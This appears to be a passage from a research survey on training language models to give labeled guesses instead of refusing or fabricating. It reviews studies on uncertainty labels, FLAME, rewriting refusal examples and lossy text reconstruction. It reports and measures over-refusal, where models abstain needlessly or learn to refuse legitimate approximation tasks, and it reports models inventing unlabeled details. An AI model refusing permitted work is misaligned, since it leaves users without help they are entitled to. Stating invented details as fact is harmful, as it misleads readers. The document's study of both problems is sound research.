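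Any detector that relies on disagreement between samples will by definition miss self-consistent errors. Even a classifier with access to the model's internal states did worse on them. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 92% of the time when the errors varied between samples, but only 79% of the time when they were self-consistent. Adding a classifier that read the internal states of a second model, Qwen, raised the 79% to 87%. Different models may also share few of these errors, since only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for Llama-3.1-70B. Checking an answer with a different model may therefore reveal more than asking the same model again.

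When a model reasons before answering, agreement among its sampled answers can be an even less reliable sign that they are correct. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, keeping each model's weights the same, and sampled eight answers per problem from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, the chance rose from 38% to 51%.

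Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which they got fewer than half the samples right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model may therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may carry confident labels. Eikema and colleagues tested only models that answered directly, so FUT's labels could be less useful on reasoning models, which are now common.

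Yona and colleagues still think faithful labels are the better goal, because refusing every doubtful answer withholds many correct ones. In their simulation, a model is wrong 25% of the time, and its confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, which is typical of published results. Cutting the errors to 5% by refusing would mean withholding 52% of the correct answers. Even if the ranking were right 85% of the time, about 28% would be withheld. This is a good reason to prefer labels to refusals when the reader can check a doubtful answer. But labels don't improve the confidence signal, so the reader has to tell right answers from wrong ones using the same weak information.

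For the lost email, the label on a reconstructed detail should depend on whether the user supplied it, not on whether the model's samples agree. If the model tends to explain a change of venue with a burst pipe, ten drafts might all include one. The faithful label for the pipe would then be "certain", even though it appears nowhere in the notes. Drafts that give no reason wouldn't lower the confidence either, because they don't contradict the pipe. Yona and colleagues exclude creative tasks from their proposal, but they argue that good labels need to identify why the model is uncertain. Here, the reason is that the detail isn't in the user's notes.

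### Whether uncertainty words have stable meanings

A model's uncertainty phrases might still be informative if it used them consistently in its own way. If "perhaps" always went with 80% agreement, a reader could learn to interpret it, whatever the word usually means. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence and calculated the average agreement for the sentences that contained each phrase.

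Within one dataset, the averages were fairly reliable, differing from the agreement on new sentences by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied them to other datasets, the error was 12 to 29 points. A reader who learned what "perhaps" meant in a model's answers about films might therefore misread it in answers about medicine.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. FUT might make the phrases more consistent because it gives each one a fixed range, but Liu and Cohan tested only models without such training. Two or three clearly different labels might also work better than nine finely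 graded ones.

### Rewarding a model for judging its own labels

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of unstable words by training on numbers first. In their method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), the model writes a confidence score after each sentence. The main reward depends on how closely these scores match the agreement between samples. Smaller rewards for correct answers, for confidence that matches accuracy and for following the format discourage the model from sacrificing these for faithfulness. Another model then turns the scores into phrases, which an operator can adapt to different readers without retraining.

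The "metacognitive" part is an extra question. After writing a response, the model predicts what share of its confidence scores are faithful. If the prediction is *f* and the true share is *g*, the trainer calculates

*Z* = 1 − (*f* − *g*)².

In the GRPO step, if a response's faithfulness reward is above the group's average, the trainer multiplies the difference by 1 + *Z*. Suppose 80% of the scores in such a response are faithful. If the model predicts 80%, the multiplier is 2, and if it predicts 30%, the multiplier is 1.75. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so an accurate prediction can't make up for bad labels.

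Liu and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 PopQA questions. The table gives averages over ten datasets, using a revised version of the faithfulness score that is less sensitive to how a model's confidence is distributed.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
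| Reinforcement learning without the extra question | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, numbers turned into phrases | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

These are strong results for small models, and turning the numbers into phrases lost almost nothing. The extra question helped Llama modestly and Qwen a great deal, so its benefit may depend heavily on the model. The choice of training questions also mattered. Liu and colleagues normally picked questions on which the model rated its own hedging as especially good or bad. When they picked questions at random instead, Qwen still reached a faithfulness of 0.76, but its accuracy fell to 23%, a large drop that can't be seen from the faithfulness score alone.

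The Llama results also show that labels can describe a model's uncertainty more accurately even as that uncertainty becomes less useful for finding errors. Adding the extra question brought the stated confidence closer to the agreement between samples, but made that agreement less predictive of correctness, worsening its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.26.

### Making the claim less specific

A model can replace a doubtful claim with a broader one that is more likely to be true, instead of labeling it. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, developed a way to control how broad the replacement is. They argue that readers and programs can use a plain, vaguer statement directly, while it is often unclear how they should act on "possibly".

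Their system samples 100 answers to a question, groups those that mean the same and starts with the most common group. It then adds other groups by closeness in meaning rather than frequency. If the most common answer for the date of Brexit were 2020, it would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 was more frequent than 2019. At each stage, a language model writes a claim that covers the answers included so far and excludes the others. In the library example, "1923" covers half of the samples, "in the 1920s" covers 90%, and a claim that also covers 1894 would be too broad to help much.

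Jiang and colleagues use held-out questions with known answers to choose how many samples a claim should cover, so that the error rate stays below a set limit with high probability. Like FUT, their system starts from agreement between samples, but it checks that agreement against the known answers. The guarantee holds only on average, for questions similar to the held-out ones. If all 100 samples wrongly name Sydney, the system has no other answer to broaden the claim with and will state the error plainly.

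Jiang and colleagues tested the system with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions and SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. The error rates stayed within the promised limits. On SimpleQA, the broader claims were right far more often than the answers left after the model refused to give its least confident ones, and the small model could surpass GPT-4o, which answered 38.2% correctly. This comparison favors the method because the grader gave full credit to any relevant statement consistent with the right answer, however vague. By a separate measure, the claims became steadily less informative as they became broader.

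Running the full system for every question takes a lot of computation, so Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same Llama model on 3,770 of the system's rewrites. The trained model could make claims in biographies less specific to match a requested level of confidence, and a larger share of the claims were true. Without this training, the model didn't follow such requests consistently.

The two approaches would produce the following versions of a doubtful detail.

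| Detail | Labeled guess | Less specific claim |
|---|---|---|
| The year the library opened | "Possibly 1923." | "In the 1920s." |
| The reason for the change of venue | "A burst pipe (my guess)." | "A problem at the library." |

For a factual request, the less specific claim is usually better than a specific one with a label. Someone writing a history of the town can repeat "in the 1920s" as it is, but might drop the "possibly" when copying "possibly 1923". A broad claim can still be false, though, and if the library opened in 1894, "in the 1920s" is an error with no label to warn the reader. The model could combine the two approaches and answer "probably in the 1920s".

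When a user asks for an approximation, the model should give a labeled guess. Someone who wants a likely year for a draft timeline needs a single year, and if the model gives a decade, she still has to choose the year herself. For the lost email, even a broader claim would be invented, because the notes don't mention a problem at the library.

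## Sorting factual requests from approximation requests

A trainer has to know whether a prompt requests a fact or an approximation before choosing the prompt's target or reward. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) based an early training method on a similar distinction. They asked a model whether each instruction needed a factual response, and applied factuality training only to those that did.

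### How FLAME sorted and trained

The method grew out of an unexpected result with biographies. When Llama-2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, wrote biographies from memory, Wikipedia supported 39.1% of its claims. With relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt, the figure rose to 55.4%. Yet after the model was fine-tuned on these better-supported biographies, the figure was only 35.7%, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on biographies written from memory. Preference training that ranked the biographies written with Wikipedia passages above those written from memory lowered the figure to 23.5%. Lin and colleagues concluded that training a model on facts it doesn't know encourages it to invent more.

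Using only the model's own writing would avoid this problem, but human responses are better examples of how to follow instructions. Lin and colleagues therefore sorted 3,200 instructions that came with human responses. They used a fine-tuned Llama-2 70B to classify whether answering each one required "the factual knowledge from Wikipedia", and it labeled 1,013 as factual.

That question is about where the knowledge comes from, not what the user would accept. The model sorted "Can you tell me a bit about what has gone into your creation?" as non-factual, though the user presumably wanted a true answer. It would probably have put both lost-email requests in the same category, since Wikipedia doesn't cover Dana's email. FLAME therefore provides evidence about sorting in general, but doesn't test the distinction comply-and-label training needs.

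In the fine-tuning stage, Lin and colleagues used the human responses as targets for non-factual instructions. For each factual instruction, they prompted the original pretrained model with five similar instructions and their human responses, then sampled ten responses. The model could copy the style of the examples while relying on its own knowledge.

In the preference stage, Lin and colleagues used DPO with two kinds of pairs. In about 18,600 pairs, the preferred response was the one the model itself scored higher for following the instruction. In about 4,200 more, all for factual instructions, the preferred response had the highest share of claims supported by Wikipedia and the rejected response had the lowest. They discarded a factual pair if its responses differed by more than half a point, on a five-point scale, in how well they followed the instruction.

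FLAME raised the share of supported claims in biographies to 47.9%, from 42.3% with standard training in both stages. GPT-4 rated its responses better on 51.2% of 805 general tasks, so the gain in accuracy did not seem to make the model less helpful.

Lin and colleagues also tested each stage without sorting. In the fine-tuning test, they mixed human-written and model-written targets for every instruction. In the preference test, which started from a model with standard fine-tuning, they created factual pairs for every instruction.

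| Stage | Sorting | Preferred to standard training | Supported claims in biographies | Correct / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | 47.6% | 48.4% | 20.5 / 21.4 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 51.2% | 49.5% | 19.9 / 19.5 |
| Preference training | No | 46.8% | 46.8% | 21.7 / 25.3 |
| Preference training | Yes | 51.7% | 45.0% | 23.7 / 30.3 |

Sorting made the model more helpful in both stages but slightly less accurate in the preference stage. These results support a narrower claim than Lin and colleagues' view that sorting is the key to their method. One non-factual instruction is to write a story about a pig that goes to the moon. Without sorting, training would favor the version with the largest share of claims that Wikipedia supports, which is a poor way to choose a story. With 805 tasks, chance alone could move each preference rate by about three points, so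 the gains in helpfulness are only suggestive.

Sorting individual sentences worked less well. Lin and colleagues tried to exclude sentences such as "Of course" from fact-checking, but the share of supported claims fell from 45.0% to 42.9%, probably because the sentence classifier made too many mistakes. Comply-and-label training would face a similar problem when a grader decides which details in a draft need labels, though current models may do this better than Llama-2.

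### Later tests of FLAME

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., October 2026) reported that FLAME's accuracy gain held up but its claim about helpfulness didn't. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the 70B models, FLAME raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 51.6% to 54.2%, about half the original gain. It had a similar advantage on general factual instructions but none on a third dataset. The judge preferred FLAME to standard training on only 37.7% of tasks. The researchers ran each version once and had to replace the unreleased reward models and a retired judge, so they can't say what caused the difference.

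They also compared FLAME with four other methods, starting all five from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. FLAME brought no significant improvement. On SimpleQA, the model declined slightly more often than before training (85.1% of questions, up from 81.2%), and its correct answers stayed at about 3%. This was not a fair test of FLAME's central idea, because the model was trained on Llama-2 70B's outputs instead of its own.

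In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) applied FLAME's fine-tuning stage to Qwen3-4B using the model's own outputs, and it still didn't help. The share of supported claims fell from 76.6% with standard fine-tuning to 73.0% in descriptions of varied subjects, and from 36.0% to 34.0% in biographies. A small model's own writing may contain too many errors to be a good training target. When they removed claims that Wikipedia didn't support and then trained the model, the shares rose to 80.1% and 42.3%.

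FLAME worked on a large model that learned from its own outputs, though it may have made that model less helpful. It failed on two smaller models. Neither later study repeated the comparison with and without sorting, so the only evidence for sorting itself is Lin and colleagues' single set of runs.

Sorting real requests is also difficult. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to pick out fact-seeking questions from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The selection was so noisy that they had Llama 4 write 7,000 new prompts instead. Requesting prompts of a particular type avoids the need to sort them, but they may be clearer than the prompts real users write.

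### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting refusals

After sorting requests, a trainer knows what a response should look like, but the training set may already contain many refusals that train the wrong behavior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of changing the examples that most affect abstention. It covers questions with no known answer or with a false premise, not approximation requests.

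They found the examples with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. If *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on example *z* and *f* measures the behavior, then

influence of *z* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

where *H* describes how the training loss curves around the model's current weights. The part −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) estimates how the weights would shift if *z* counted for more, and ∇*f* converts that shift into a change in behavior. Here *f* was the average log probability that the model gave to abstaining answers on 300 questions. A positive influence therefore predicts that more weight on the example would make the model abstain more.

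Luo and colleagues ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by influence and took the top 1,600 and the bottom 1,600. For each group separately, they deleted the examples, doubled their weight or rewrote the responses, then retrained the model. A rewritten response was either a stock abstention or a stock agreement such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

Deleting and upweighting had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, while rewriting had much stronger effects. Stock abstentions made all four models abstain more on unanswerable questions, and stock agreements made them abstain less. The table shows the effect of stock abstentions. The first number in each cell is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and the second is the percentage of its abstentions that were warranted.

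| Model | No change | 1,600 random examples rewritten | Highest-influence examples rewritten | Lowest-influence examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35 / 66 | 39 / 66 | 43 / 63 | 49 / 62 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48 / 75 | 48 / 67 | 56 / 69 | 63 / 64 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42 / 73 | 47 / 72 | 63 / 66 | 49 / 72 |
| OLMo2-7B | 47 / 77 | 50 / 73 | 60 / 71 | 63 / 68 |

The extra over-refusal wasn't negligible, though Luo and colleagues describe it as minor. In the last row, rewriting the lowest-influence examples left the share of correct decisions about whether to abstain at 70%, because the additional needless abstentions roughly canceled out the additional warranted ones.

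For comply-and-label training, these results suggest rewriting harmful refusals instead of just deleting them. A trainer could measure *f* on refusals of approximation requests, rank the training examples by how much they encourage such refusals, and replace the responses in the highest-ranked examples with labeled guesses. The ranking may not need to come from the model being trained, since a ranking from OLMo2-1B also generally beat random selection on the three other models.

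Labeled guesses may not work as well as stock phrases. Luo and colleagues drew their replacements from pools of 80 abstentions and 20 agreements, all general enough to fit any question. A labeled guess has to fit its specific request, so the model has more to learn from each example. Luo and colleagues say their approach best suits behaviors with clear opposites, such as abstaining and complying.

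Changing 2.5% of the training examples to stock agreements was enough to make the models abstain less on unanswerable questions, even though the agreements contained no false facts. A trainer who rewrites refusals without sorting the requests could do the same damage. One influential example in the study asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response says that a fictional character has none. That response is right for a user who wants a fact, but someone making a prop for a school play would want an invented number, and the trainer can't tell from the request which user is asking.

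### A contrastive set with four cells

A training set for comply-and-label training could include both factual requests and approximation requests, with some of each type about content the model knows and some about content it doesn't. The hypothetical examples below assume that the model knows the height of the Eiffel Tower but nothing about the clock tower in Harwick, an invented town.

| Request type | Content | Full request | Target response |
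|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Known | "How tall is the Eiffel Tower? I need the exact figure, not a rough guess." | "330 metres." |
| Factual | Unknown | "How tall is the Harwick clock tower? I need the exact figure, not a rough guess." | "I don't know how tall it is." |
| Approximation | Known | "How tall is the Eiffel Tower? I need a rough guess, not the exact figure." | "About 330 metres. I know this figure, so it isn't a guess." |
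| Approximation | Unknown | "How tall is the Harwick clock tower? I need a rough guess, not the exact figure." | "Perhaps 20 metres. I have no figure for this tower, so I'm guessing from what seems typical for a small town." |

Without the plain answer about the Eiffel Tower, a model could learn to decline whenever a user asks for an exact figure, and it could learn to answer everything if no example said "I don't know". The approximate height of the Eiffel Tower is labeled as known, because calling it a guess would teach the model to feign uncertainty. The last example teaches the model to give a labeled guess instead of refusing. Each response also needs its own reward, along the lines of the scoring rules discussed earlier.

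The factual and approximation requests contain the same words after the question, in a different order. Neither a single word nor the topic can indicate the type, since both towers appear with both types. But a model trained on only these two endings could still memorize the phrase "not the exact figure". The trainer would need many varied pairs, including some where only the user's purpose differs. For example, a user might want the height for an engraved plaque or for a quick sketch of the skyline. Words such as "plaque" and "sketch" would have to appear equally often in both types. As a check, a classifier that counts words and ignores their order should predict the type no better than chance.

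A trainer could check which facts a model has learned with the test from Becker and colleagues. They broke each reference response into separate claims, wrote five questions about each claim and sampled two answers per question from the model. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. Because the test compares answers with a reference, a model that always named Sydney as Australia's capital would fail it despite being consistent. For Qwen3-4B, 79.4% of the claims that depended on stored knowledge counted as known.

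Becker and colleagues then removed the unknown claims from the training responses. This raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%. But the model declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. Comply-and-label training could apply the same test but delete unknown claims only from responses to factual requests. For approximation requests, the trainer would keep a plausible detail and label it.

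In a task like the lost email, the facts come from the notes, so the trainer can directly control which ones are available. For example, deleting the note that mentions the £400 deposit makes the answer to "How much was the deposit?" unknown.

### Requests that don't fit neatly

Many users would ask only "How tall is the Harwick clock tower?", which doesn't show whether they want a guess. When the answer is short, the model can both admit that it doesn't know and offer a guess: "I don't know. If a guess would help, I'd say about 20 metres." A trainer should use this target only for ambiguous requests. If the model learned to add a guess to every "I don't know", people who had asked for an exact figure would get numbers they didn't want, and some would remember the number but forget that it was a guess.

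Longer tasks and risky ones need a different target response. Writing a whole email for someone who wanted only the facts wastes her time, so the model could say what the notes establish and offer to draft the rest. If a wrong guess could cause harm, as with the blurry pill bottle in OpenAI's guidance, the model should ask a question first. These responses probably need their own training examples. When Luo and colleagues taught models to abstain on questions with unknown answers or false premises, abstention rose much less on questions that lacked necessary context.

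Some factual requests permit guessing, as in "How tall is it? If you don't know, guess." The user still prefers the fact, so the target depends on whether the model has learned it. For the Eiffel Tower the target is a plain "330 metres", and for the clock tower it is "I don't know, but my guess is 20 metres." The trainer needs both examples, because if permission appeared only with facts the model hasn't learned, the model could learn to guess whenever a user allowed it. A guess still needs a label when the user has permitted it. For something like the MD5 hash of "gremlin", the most useful response is to explain that any guess would almost certainly be wrong.

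Models may need direct training to follow such permissions. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to meet a requested level of factual accuracy. Before training, requesting higher accuracy didn't consistently raise Mistral-7B's accuracy, but afterward it did. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a much weaker response when they stated a penalty in the prompt and used reinforcement learning. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that fine-tuning explains the difference in results, but they give some reason to begin training with worked examples.

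A request can also sound like it is asking for an approximation when the result will be used as fact. Suppose the user writes, "Reconstruct Dana's email so I can forward it to the town hall as proof of the deposit date." If the user left out the note beneath the draft, the town hall would think the wording was Dana's. The model should decline to write the email as evidence. It could instead help the user write a message in her own name that gives the £400 deposit and its due date as she remembers them. If the user wanted the draft only to jog her memory, a normal labeled reconstruction would be fine.

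Users often don't state their purpose, so no sorter can catch every such case. For documents that people commonly pass on, such as minutes or medical histories, a trainer could train the model to put labels inside the text by default. Requests for references can also mix the two types, because a user may accept an approximate summary but still need the source to exist.

### What sorting errors do to training

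If the sorter puts a request in the wrong category, the trainer will reward the wrong response. The damage depends on whether the model can reproduce the content accurately.

| Sorting error | Known content | Unknown content |
|---|---|---|
| Factual request treated as an approximation | The model adds a needless comment to a correct answer. | The model learns to guess where it should say "I don't know." |
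| Approximation treated as a factual request | The user gets a more exact answer than she needed. | The model learns to refuse a legitimate task. |

Sorting errors are much more serious when the request is for content the model doesn't know. If the trainer applies the rubric for approximation requests to "What exactly did the email say?", the model learns to offer a labeled draft to someone who asked for the real text. Whether the model then also starts guessing without labels is a separate question.

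The opposite error teaches fabrication-averse refusal directly, since every draft then scores below a refusal.

Luo and colleagues' experiment with random examples suggests that even a few such errors might matter. They replaced 2.5% of the training responses with abstentions, whether or not the instruction called for one. Qwen3.5-2B still abstained on 48% of unanswerable questions, but the share of its abstentions that were warranted fell from 75% to 67%. That share barely changed in two of the other models, so the risk seems to vary between models.

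Even an accurate sorter can produce a poor training set if approximation requests are rare. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 requests are factual, and the sorter classifies 95% of each type correctly. It would identify 950 of the 1,000 approximation requests but also put 450 factual requests among them. Almost a third of the examples that teach the model to guess would be factual requests. Of the 8,600 requests sorted as factual, only 50 would be approximation requests.

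If the trainer added a second sorter whose errors were unrelated to the first's, and kept only requests that both classified as approximations, the share of factual requests among them would fall from 32% to about 2%. The improvement would be smaller if, as is likely, the two models misclassified many of the same requests. Discarding requests the sorters disagreed on would also remove many ambiguous ones, which the trainer would have to replace with examples written for that purpose.

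## Reconstructing a text from a lossy compression

Reconstructing a text from a lossy compression requires guessing, so the request is easy to sort. A program discards part of the text to save space, and a language model later writes a plausible version of the original from what is left, known as the skeleton. Some of the reconstruction is given, because it appears in the skeleton. Some is inferred from strong clues, such as "documentation" from "dcmnttn". The rest is invented, because the skeleton leaves many possibilities open. Unlike the lost email, the original still exists during training, so a trainer can check both the reconstruction and its labels.

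### Scoring the labels

Take this invented news item:

> The Harwick ferry broke down on Tuesday after its engine overheated. Forty passengers waited two hours for a replacement bus. The operator has promised full refunds by Friday.

Deleting half of its 28 words could leave this skeleton:

> Harwick ferry broke down Tuesday engine. Passengers waited hours replacement. Operator promised refunds by.

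A model might return the following, with brackets around the details it labels as guesses:

> The Harwick ferry broke down on Tuesday when its engine [caught fire]. Passengers waited [three] hours for a replacement ferry. The operator promised [full] refunds by [Friday].

Ignoring small words such as "on" and "its", the model added five details.

| Added detail | Original | Correct? | Labeled? |
|---|---|---|---|
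| The engine caught fire | It overheated | No | Yes |
| Three hours | Two hours | No | Yes |
| A replacement ferry | A replacement bus | No | No |
| Full refunds | Full refunds | Yes | Yes |
| By Friday | By Friday | Yes | Yes |

Label recall is the share of wrong details that carry a label, here two of three, or 67%. Label precision is the share of labeled details that are wrong, here two of four, or 50%. The model could instead label the whole text once, with a sentence such as "This is a reconstruction." That label would also cover seven details from the skeleton: the Harwick ferry, the breakdown, Tuesday, the engine, the wait, the replacement and the promise of refunds.

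| Labeling | Label recall | Label precision |
|---|---|---|
| The four labels above | 67% | 50% |
| A label on every added detail | 100% | 60% |
| One label over the whole text | 100% | 25% |

A single label on the whole text covers every error, but its precision equals the text's error rate, so it doesn't help a reader find the errors.

Precision would still be a poor training reward. If the model had guessed all five details correctly and labeled them all, its precision would be zero, even though every label would be honest. So rewarding precision would teach a model to stop labeling its guesses as it got better at guessing. A trainer could use the skeleton to decide which details need labels, and the original to measure how useful those labels are.

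Neither measure covers omissions. The reconstruction leaves out the number of passengers, and readers could not learn from labels on the remaining words that the original included it.

### What survives deletion

Zou, Tong and Li (2026), in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, tested such reconstructions on BBC news articles, keeping between 10% and 90% of the text. They compared several ways of choosing what to delete:

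- **Step** removes characters at regular intervals, ignoring word boundaries.
- **WordLen** removes spaces, then vowels, then short words and the ends of long ones.
- **WordFreq** sorts words into three classes by how common they are in English. It deletes from each class in proportion to the class's share of the text, choosing words at random and keeping punctuation and numerals.
- **LP** also sorts the text into classes, but calculates how much to delete from each.
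- **Entropy** uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to find the words that are easiest to predict from their context, and deletes those first. Hybrid methods combine this with word frequency.

LP starts from the similarity score *B* after deleting a whole class, such as all punctuation. It assumes that deleting a fraction *w* of the class leaves a score of 1 − *w*(1 − *B*). For example, if deleting all the punctuation leaves 0.95, deleting half should leave 0.975. LP then chooses what fraction of each class to delete, maximizing the product of these scores across all classes while deleting enough text.

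Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, reconstructed most of the articles, and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was used in later tests. The table gives the results for WordFreq. BERTScore measures similarity of meaning and ROUGE-L measures shared wording, both with a maximum of 1. "Names" covers people, places and other named entities. For the last column, Claude Opus 5 judged whether three to five facts from each article had survived. GPT-5.6, the other judge, counted slightly fewer facts as surviving.

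| Text kept | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Original names present | Names not in the original | Facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 94% | 4% | 93% |
| 70% | 0.96 | 0.82 | 85% | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.66 | 72% | 13% | 56% |
| 30% | 0.89 | 0.45 | 54% | 16% | 34% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.19 | 27% | 24% | 12% |

BERTScore barely drops when facts are lost, because fluent news stories resemble one another. When Step kept half of the characters, reconstructions scored above 0.80 but preserved about 1% of the facts. At 50% retention, LP had a higher BERTScore than WordFreq, but its reconstructions contained only 65% of the original names, compared with 72% for WordFreq. A trainer who rewarded a model for similarity alone might therefore get fluent text with the wrong names.

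Mild compression is the safest setting but saves little space. Skeletons that kept 80–90% of the text took up 43–50% of the original bytes after ordinary lossless compression, compared with 51% for the losslessly compressed full text.

Zou and colleagues also had four people check facts in 54 reconstructions without knowing how much text had been deleted. The test covered LP and a six-class version of WordFreq. With half of the text kept, 47–58% of the facts were intact, 29–35% were distorted and 13–18% were missing. With 10% kept, 1–5% were intact and most of the rest were missing. Only four of the 54 reconstructions contained a claim with no basis in the original.

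Most of the errors that need labels are therefore altered details in otherwise accurate sentences, such as the fire in the ferry's engine. Labeling the whole sentence would also cast doubt on the ferry, the engine and Tuesday, which are correct. Some distortions are obvious, as when a reconstruction turned "general election" into "general Kennedy", but others, such as "three hours", give a reader no reason to question them.

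### Which added details need a label

The deletion method affects how informative a label is. When half of the text was kept, WordFreq left 62% of the names in the skeleton, and the model recovered about a third of the rest. WordLen left only 14% intact, but the model recovered 73% of the others, because a name without vowels is still a strong clue.

These figures allow a rough estimate of label precision, the share of labeled names that are wrong, if the model labeled every name that didn't appear intact in the skeleton. For every 100 names in the original, the model recovered about 12 after WordFreq deletion and added about 11 wrong ones, so label precision would be about 11 out of 23, or 47%. After WordLen deletion, it recovered about 63 and added about 16 wrong ones, which lowers the precision to about 16 out of 79, or 20%. These estimates assume that names match one to one and that the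 model didn't alter names it had been given. Labels on names inferred from strong clues would mostly be needless warnings, so a trainer might want a weaker label for those names or none at all.

The instructions also affect how much a model invents. Zou and colleagues told the models to add no new facts but to produce text of about the original length. A model can't do both when only 10% of the text is left. Gemini 2.5 Flash added little to WordFreq skeletons under one prompt, producing texts only 19% as long as the originals, but wrote texts of about the original length from the same kind of skeleton under another. The prompt is the more likely cause of this difference, since the same model produced both results, though Zou and colleagues attribute the longer texts to the newer model.

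At 10%, only 24% of the names in WordFreq reconstructions were absent from the original, compared with 54% for Entropy. The researchers attribute the difference to WordFreq keeping names in the skeleton, but the Entropy reconstructions were also 28% longer than the originals, which left more room for invention. Before training a model to fill gaps, it would be worth testing how much a clearer prompt changes its output. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also instructed not to add commentary, so the experiment measures how accurately models reconstruct a text but not how well they can label their guesses.

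### Turning reconstructions into training data

Zou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on 2,000 passages, using the original text as the target for each skeleton. When the skeletons kept half of the text, the model's BERTScore rose from 0.90 to 0.96, slightly above Gemini's 0.95.

The original text is a risky target for comply-and-label training. The ferry skeleton omits the passengers' two-hour wait, so training on "two hours" would reward the model for stating a detail it couldn't have known. FLAME's tests with biographies suggest that this can encourage a model to invent more. A safer target would be the model's own reconstruction with the added details labeled.

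If the compression method deletes whole words, a program could draft those labels by comparing the reconstruction with the skeleton and marking every new word. A second step would remove the labels from words such as "the" and "on". This would take little compute and wouldn't depend on the model's ability to judge its own certainty. Labeling the lost email is harder, because a draft may paraphrase the notes, and the program would mark the paraphrases as guesses.

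The trainer can use the same skeleton for a contrasting factual request. If a user asks exactly how long the passengers waited, the target response should state that the surviving text gives only "hours". The trainer should use texts that the model hasn't seen. The model may have memorized a well-known article, in which case "two hours" would be a recollection instead of a guess. Zou and colleagues warn that their public texts may have been easier to reconstruct for this reason.

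### When only the meaning has to survive

An earlier study, *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models* by Gilbert, Sandborn and colleagues, used a looser standard. They asked GPT-4 to compress excerpts from ten short stories, then pasted the results into separate chats and asked for the originals. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 reduced the excerpts by 82.5% on average, compared with 46.9% for zlib, a standard lossless program. But GPT-4 discarded information to do this, and the wording of its reconstructions often differed considerably from the originals.

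When the prompt required perfect reconstruction, GPT-4 compressed the text by only 42.3%, less than zlib, and still made errors. It came close to the exact text for four stories, including "Flowers for Algernon" and "Cathedral". These stories are well known, so it may have memorized some of the wording.

Gilbert and colleagues proposed a score that multiplies the fractional reduction in a text's size by the similarity in meaning between the original and the reconstruction. GPT-4 with the basic prompt scored about 0.76 before scaling, well above zlib's 0.47, although zlib restored every word. A method that discarded 95% of a story and then wrote a loosely similar one, with a similarity of 0.85, would score 0.81, higher than both. The score would be unsuitable for comply-and-label training because it would reward a model for discarding facts and inventing replacements.

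For some tasks, the wording of the original is unimportant. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed answers written by Claude models. On competition mathematics, a full solution compressed to 7.3% of its original size. When the model first rewrote the solution as briefly as possible while leaving enough to infer the answer, the result compressed to 3.9%. Generating ten rewrites and keeping the most compressible lowered this to 3.4%, with accuracy within a few percentage points of that of a randomly chosen rewrite.

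Another method tested was based on the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Claude Opus, a larger model, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. A receiver running an identical copy of Haiku can regenerate the questions, so the sender needs to transmit only the ten answers, which take 10 bits.

On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially couldn't, having Opus answer Haiku's questions corrected between 7% and 72% of Haiku's answers, depending on the benchmark. Much of the gain came from making Haiku reconsider its work. On GSM8K's school math problems, Haiku corrected 23% of its answers with Opus's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. On AIME's harder competition problems, it did slightly better answering its own questions. Opus also had the correct solution when answering, which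 a sender in ordinary use wouldn't always have.

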